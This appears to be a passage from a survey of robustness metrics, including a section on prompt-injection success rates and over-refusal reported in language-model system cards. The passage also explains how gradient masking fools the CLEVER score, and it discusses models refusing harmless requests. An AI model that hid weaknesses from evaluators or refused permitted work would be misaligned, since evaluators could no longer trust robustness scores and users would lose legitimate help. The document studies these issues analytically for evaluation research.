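Sun and colleagues then exploited the weakness. They discarded hard images partway through training, used easy images more often, and searched for the noise most likely to make the model misclassify the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, their model had an average radius of 0.760, compared with 0.562 for plain training on noisy images and 0.757 for the best earlier method. But it classified only 59.3% of the images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the plainly trained model. Of the ten papers in their survey that adapted the underlying model and claimed a new record, seven based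 the claim on average radius without showing an improvement at every radius.

The gain included a real improvement at a radius of 1.0, where their model had a certified accuracy of 38.9%, against 23.7% for plain training. The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it can hide a crossing between two models' curves, just as the area under a security evaluation curve can. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius instead. Where the number of noisy copies varies, they recommend reporting the whole distribution of p, and calling one model better in all settings only if it has more images with p above each threshold from 0.5 to 1.

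### CLEVER

Proofs of robustness are hard to obtain for most ordinary networks, and an attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER to estimate the lower limit without running an attack.

Let g(x) be the gap between the model's score for the predicted class and its score for another class. The other class can't overtake until the gap reaches zero. If the gap never changes by more than L per unit of distance near the image, the attacker needs a change of at least

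g(x) / L.

If the gap is 2 and L is 10, that is 0.2. To estimate L, CLEVER computes the model's gradient at many random points around the image. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima such as record floods, to estimate the steepest slope from the largest gradients in the sample.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that gradient masking can make a fragile model look robust. Rounding each pixel to one of 256 levels barely changes what a model does but hides its gradient, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and returns a very high robustness score. CLEVER was not designed for functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a short, very steep ramp. The random points that CLEVER samples almost never land on a ramp, so the score is just as wrong.

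Goodfellow's wider objection is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the CLEVER score is for designers who know how their model works. These designers can use Athalye and colleagues' method of ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. With this method, the average score for randomly chosen target classes on a large ImageNet network fell from 0.356 to 0.262 when they added a coarse rounding step, and to 0.278 when they added JPEG compression. A defence therefore no longer gets a higher score by hiding its gradient.

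This answers Goodfellow's example but not the wider objection, because the tester still has to notice the problem and know how to work around it. CLEVER needs much the same expertise as an adaptive attack. The estimate can also be loose. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.049, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.264. Even if the score is a true lower limit, the smallest successful change could be anywhere between these two figures, a fivefold range.

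### Probabilistic robustness

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any perturbation in the norm ball causes an error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the model to be right on most perturbations. It draws perturbations at random from the ball and counts an image as robust if the share that causes an error is at most a tolerance ρ, such as 1%. Probabilistic robustness is the average share of random perturbations that leave the label correct.

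Robustness to random perturbations can give a completely different result from worst-case accuracy. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained in 13 ways, and the table shows three of them on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations are uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value, close to the usual 8/255. The last column multiplies the previous column by clean accuracy, so that images the model misclassifies without noise also count as errors.

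| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Random noise, correctly classified images only | Random noise, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 92.6% |
| On randomly perturbed images | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 93.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% |

An attacker with full access can fool the ordinary model on every image, but random noise rarely does. For about 90% of the images the model classifies correctly, less than 1% of random perturbations cause an error. The first result applies to attackers, who search for perturbations that work, and the second to sources such as a noisy camera sensor, which produces perturbations more or less at random.

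Zhang and colleagues find that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it, and suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. Their measure excludes images that the model misclassifies without noise, because being consistently wrong isn't robustness. That is a fair reason to give such images no credit, but excluding them from the denominator also hides how many there are. When all images are counted, the adversarially trained model's accuracy under this noise is about nine percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. With noise four times as large, it classifies 79.5% of images correctly, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary model. The better model for a noisy camera therefore depends on the amount of noise.

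Repetition also helps an attacker who guesses at random. A model that is "99% robust" to random changes has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent guesses, so it may offer little protection on a site that allows unlimited uploads.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. The model's worst-case accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence. They propose adversarial sparsity to measure the difference between the defended and undefended models.

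For L∞, they start with a random perturbation that shifts every value by exactly ε, up or down. They let an attack change only a few of these shifts, chosen at random, and increase the number until the attack finds an adversarial example. Sparsity is the average number of values the attack needs, so a higher figure means adversarial examples are rarer. For L2, they choose a random direction and measure the angle by which the attack has to turn away from it. They repeat this for 100 random starts per image and include only images on which the model is vulnerable.

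JPEG compression can raise sparsity without improving worst-case accuracy. Strong gradient-based attacks reduce a CIFAR-10 model to 0% accuracy with or without compression, but compression raises L∞ sparsity from 56.8 values to 80.9. If adversarial perturbations were scattered at random, each additional value would roughly halve their number, so the 24 extra values would make them about 17 million times rarer. Under L2, compression slightly lowered sparsity, so any protection it gives doesn't extend to both norms.

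Among strong defences, robust accuracy and sparsity often rank models in opposite orders. One large model had 65.8% robust accuracy under L∞ and a sparsity of 202, while a smaller one trained with Madry and colleagues' method had 47.2% and 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training makes the images that are easiest to protect fully robust, which removes them from the sparsity average. For example, if one image needs 100 values and another 300, the average is 200. A defence that completely protects the second image lowers the average to 100, even though the model is safer.

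Sparsity is therefore a poor way to rank models that are vulnerable on different images. It is more useful for research on weak defences, which all have zero accuracy under attack. Olivier and Raj used it to find that several ways of altering training images, such as joining pieces of different pictures, make adversarial examples rarer even without adversarial training. They want accuracy to remain the main measure for strong defences. Sparsity also depends on the attack, since a weak attack would need more freedom to succeed, which would make the model look better.

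### Attempts and refusals in system cards

Language-model developers have begun to publish some of the eight quantities in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. The clearest examples concern prompt injections hidden in web pages or files. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by task type, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives later figures for several developers' models. The first row of the table comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

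| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| The same, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% in 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | not given | 2.0% in 15 |

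Only the last two rows come from the same test, so only they compare different developers' models directly. An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 against Opus 5.

Readers can't calculate the last column from the one before it. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, almost twice the measured rate. The scenarios evidently differ in difficulty, as harmful requests do, so developers have to measure how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

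An attack success rate of zero should also be reported with its sample size. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Real attackers, however, don't sample at random. Willison (2026) makes this point about 6,000 failed injection attempts, which don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail. Willison also advises against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage, a judgement based on severity, which success rates don't measure.

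A model could avoid every harmful request by refusing everything, so developers also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 puts its over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June 2026, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones, which testing only malicious requests would have missed.

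These refusal tests don't fully measure how much usefulness an agent loses by resisting prompt injection. An agent that ignores every instruction in a file would be hard to attack this way, but useless to someone who asks it to follow the instructions in an attached document. To measure that loss, developers would need to run ordinary tasks of that kind with the same safeguards switched on.

Companies vary widely in what they test and report. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026. Anthropic tested prompt injection on four types of task and showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one type of task in its GPT-5.5 card, Google published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta used a public set of 97 tasks. A buyer could not have used these documents to compare the models even on number of attempts.

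### What the standards ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST also warns that organisations may have to trade accuracy against robustness. A paper that follows the taxonomy would have a clear threat model and use the same terms as other papers. But the taxonomy doesn't set a perturbation budget, number of attempts or pass mark.

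ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys three ways to assess robustness: statistical tests, mathematical proofs and trials in realistic conditions. The second part, from 2023, gives a method for using proofs. The tester states a property, such as a stable label, and the range of inputs over which it must hold, but still has to choose a range that matters in practice. If the range is a norm ball in which the true class of some images changes, a valid proof can certify the wrong label, as happened with the MNIST defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

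Neither document provides a common form with all eight quantities, so a developer could follow both and still publish results that nobody can compare with a competitor's.

### One score or a full report

A single score makes it easy to rank many methods and to see whether a new one improves on the last. However, readers may forget that a good score is not enough. Croce and colleagues, who built the RobustBench leaderboard around one score, call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient".

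A score that combines several measurements still depends on the choice of measurements, scaling and weights. Zhang and colleagues combine clean accuracy, two kinds of robustness, training time and how well robustness carries over to new images. They rescale each measurement so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then take a weighted sum. With equal weights, adversarial training ranks highest.

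This rescaling makes each score depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Their CIFAR-10 results show this even with only two equally weighted measurements, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. A defence called CLP then scores 0.68, and the undefended model scores 0.50. If a related defence called ALP, which has the lowest clean accuracy, is left out, CLP has the lowest clean accuracy instead and its score drops to 0.50. CLP then ties with the undefended model, which AutoAttack fools every time, even though neither model has changed. AttackBench's optimality score has a similar weakness, because its best curve depends on which attacks are included.

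A full report avoids such formulas but gives authors more numbers to choose from. Someone describing Claude Opus 4.6 could truthfully say that prompt injection succeeded 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% or 78.6% of the time. A company would be tempted to advertise the lowest figure, and a competitor to quote the highest. Full reports also take more work to produce. In the worked example, people had to inspect 658 pictures for one attack at one budget, and the researchers had to retrain the filter for every run.

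Even with a full report, it is often unclear which of two methods is better. A rival attack on the marketplace might have a confirmed success rate of 44% but need only 90 queries per picture instead of 900. A seller whose account gets suspended after a few hundred queries would prefer it, but a seller with many accounts would not. Anyone ranking the two attacks would have to decide which seller matters more.

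Researchers can report a headline number without hiding the choice behind it if they choose the measure before the experiment and base it on a stated attacker. For an attacker trying to post handgun pictures on an online marketplace, it might be the share of pictures that get past the real site within ten attempts and 1,000 queries and that people still recognise as handguns. The other measurements would go in a table with the same rows in every paper, including rows where the new method does worse. If papers also published the results for each picture, readers concerned with a different attacker could rank the methods again. Researchers in the field would still have to agree on the rows, and someone would have to pay for the human checks.
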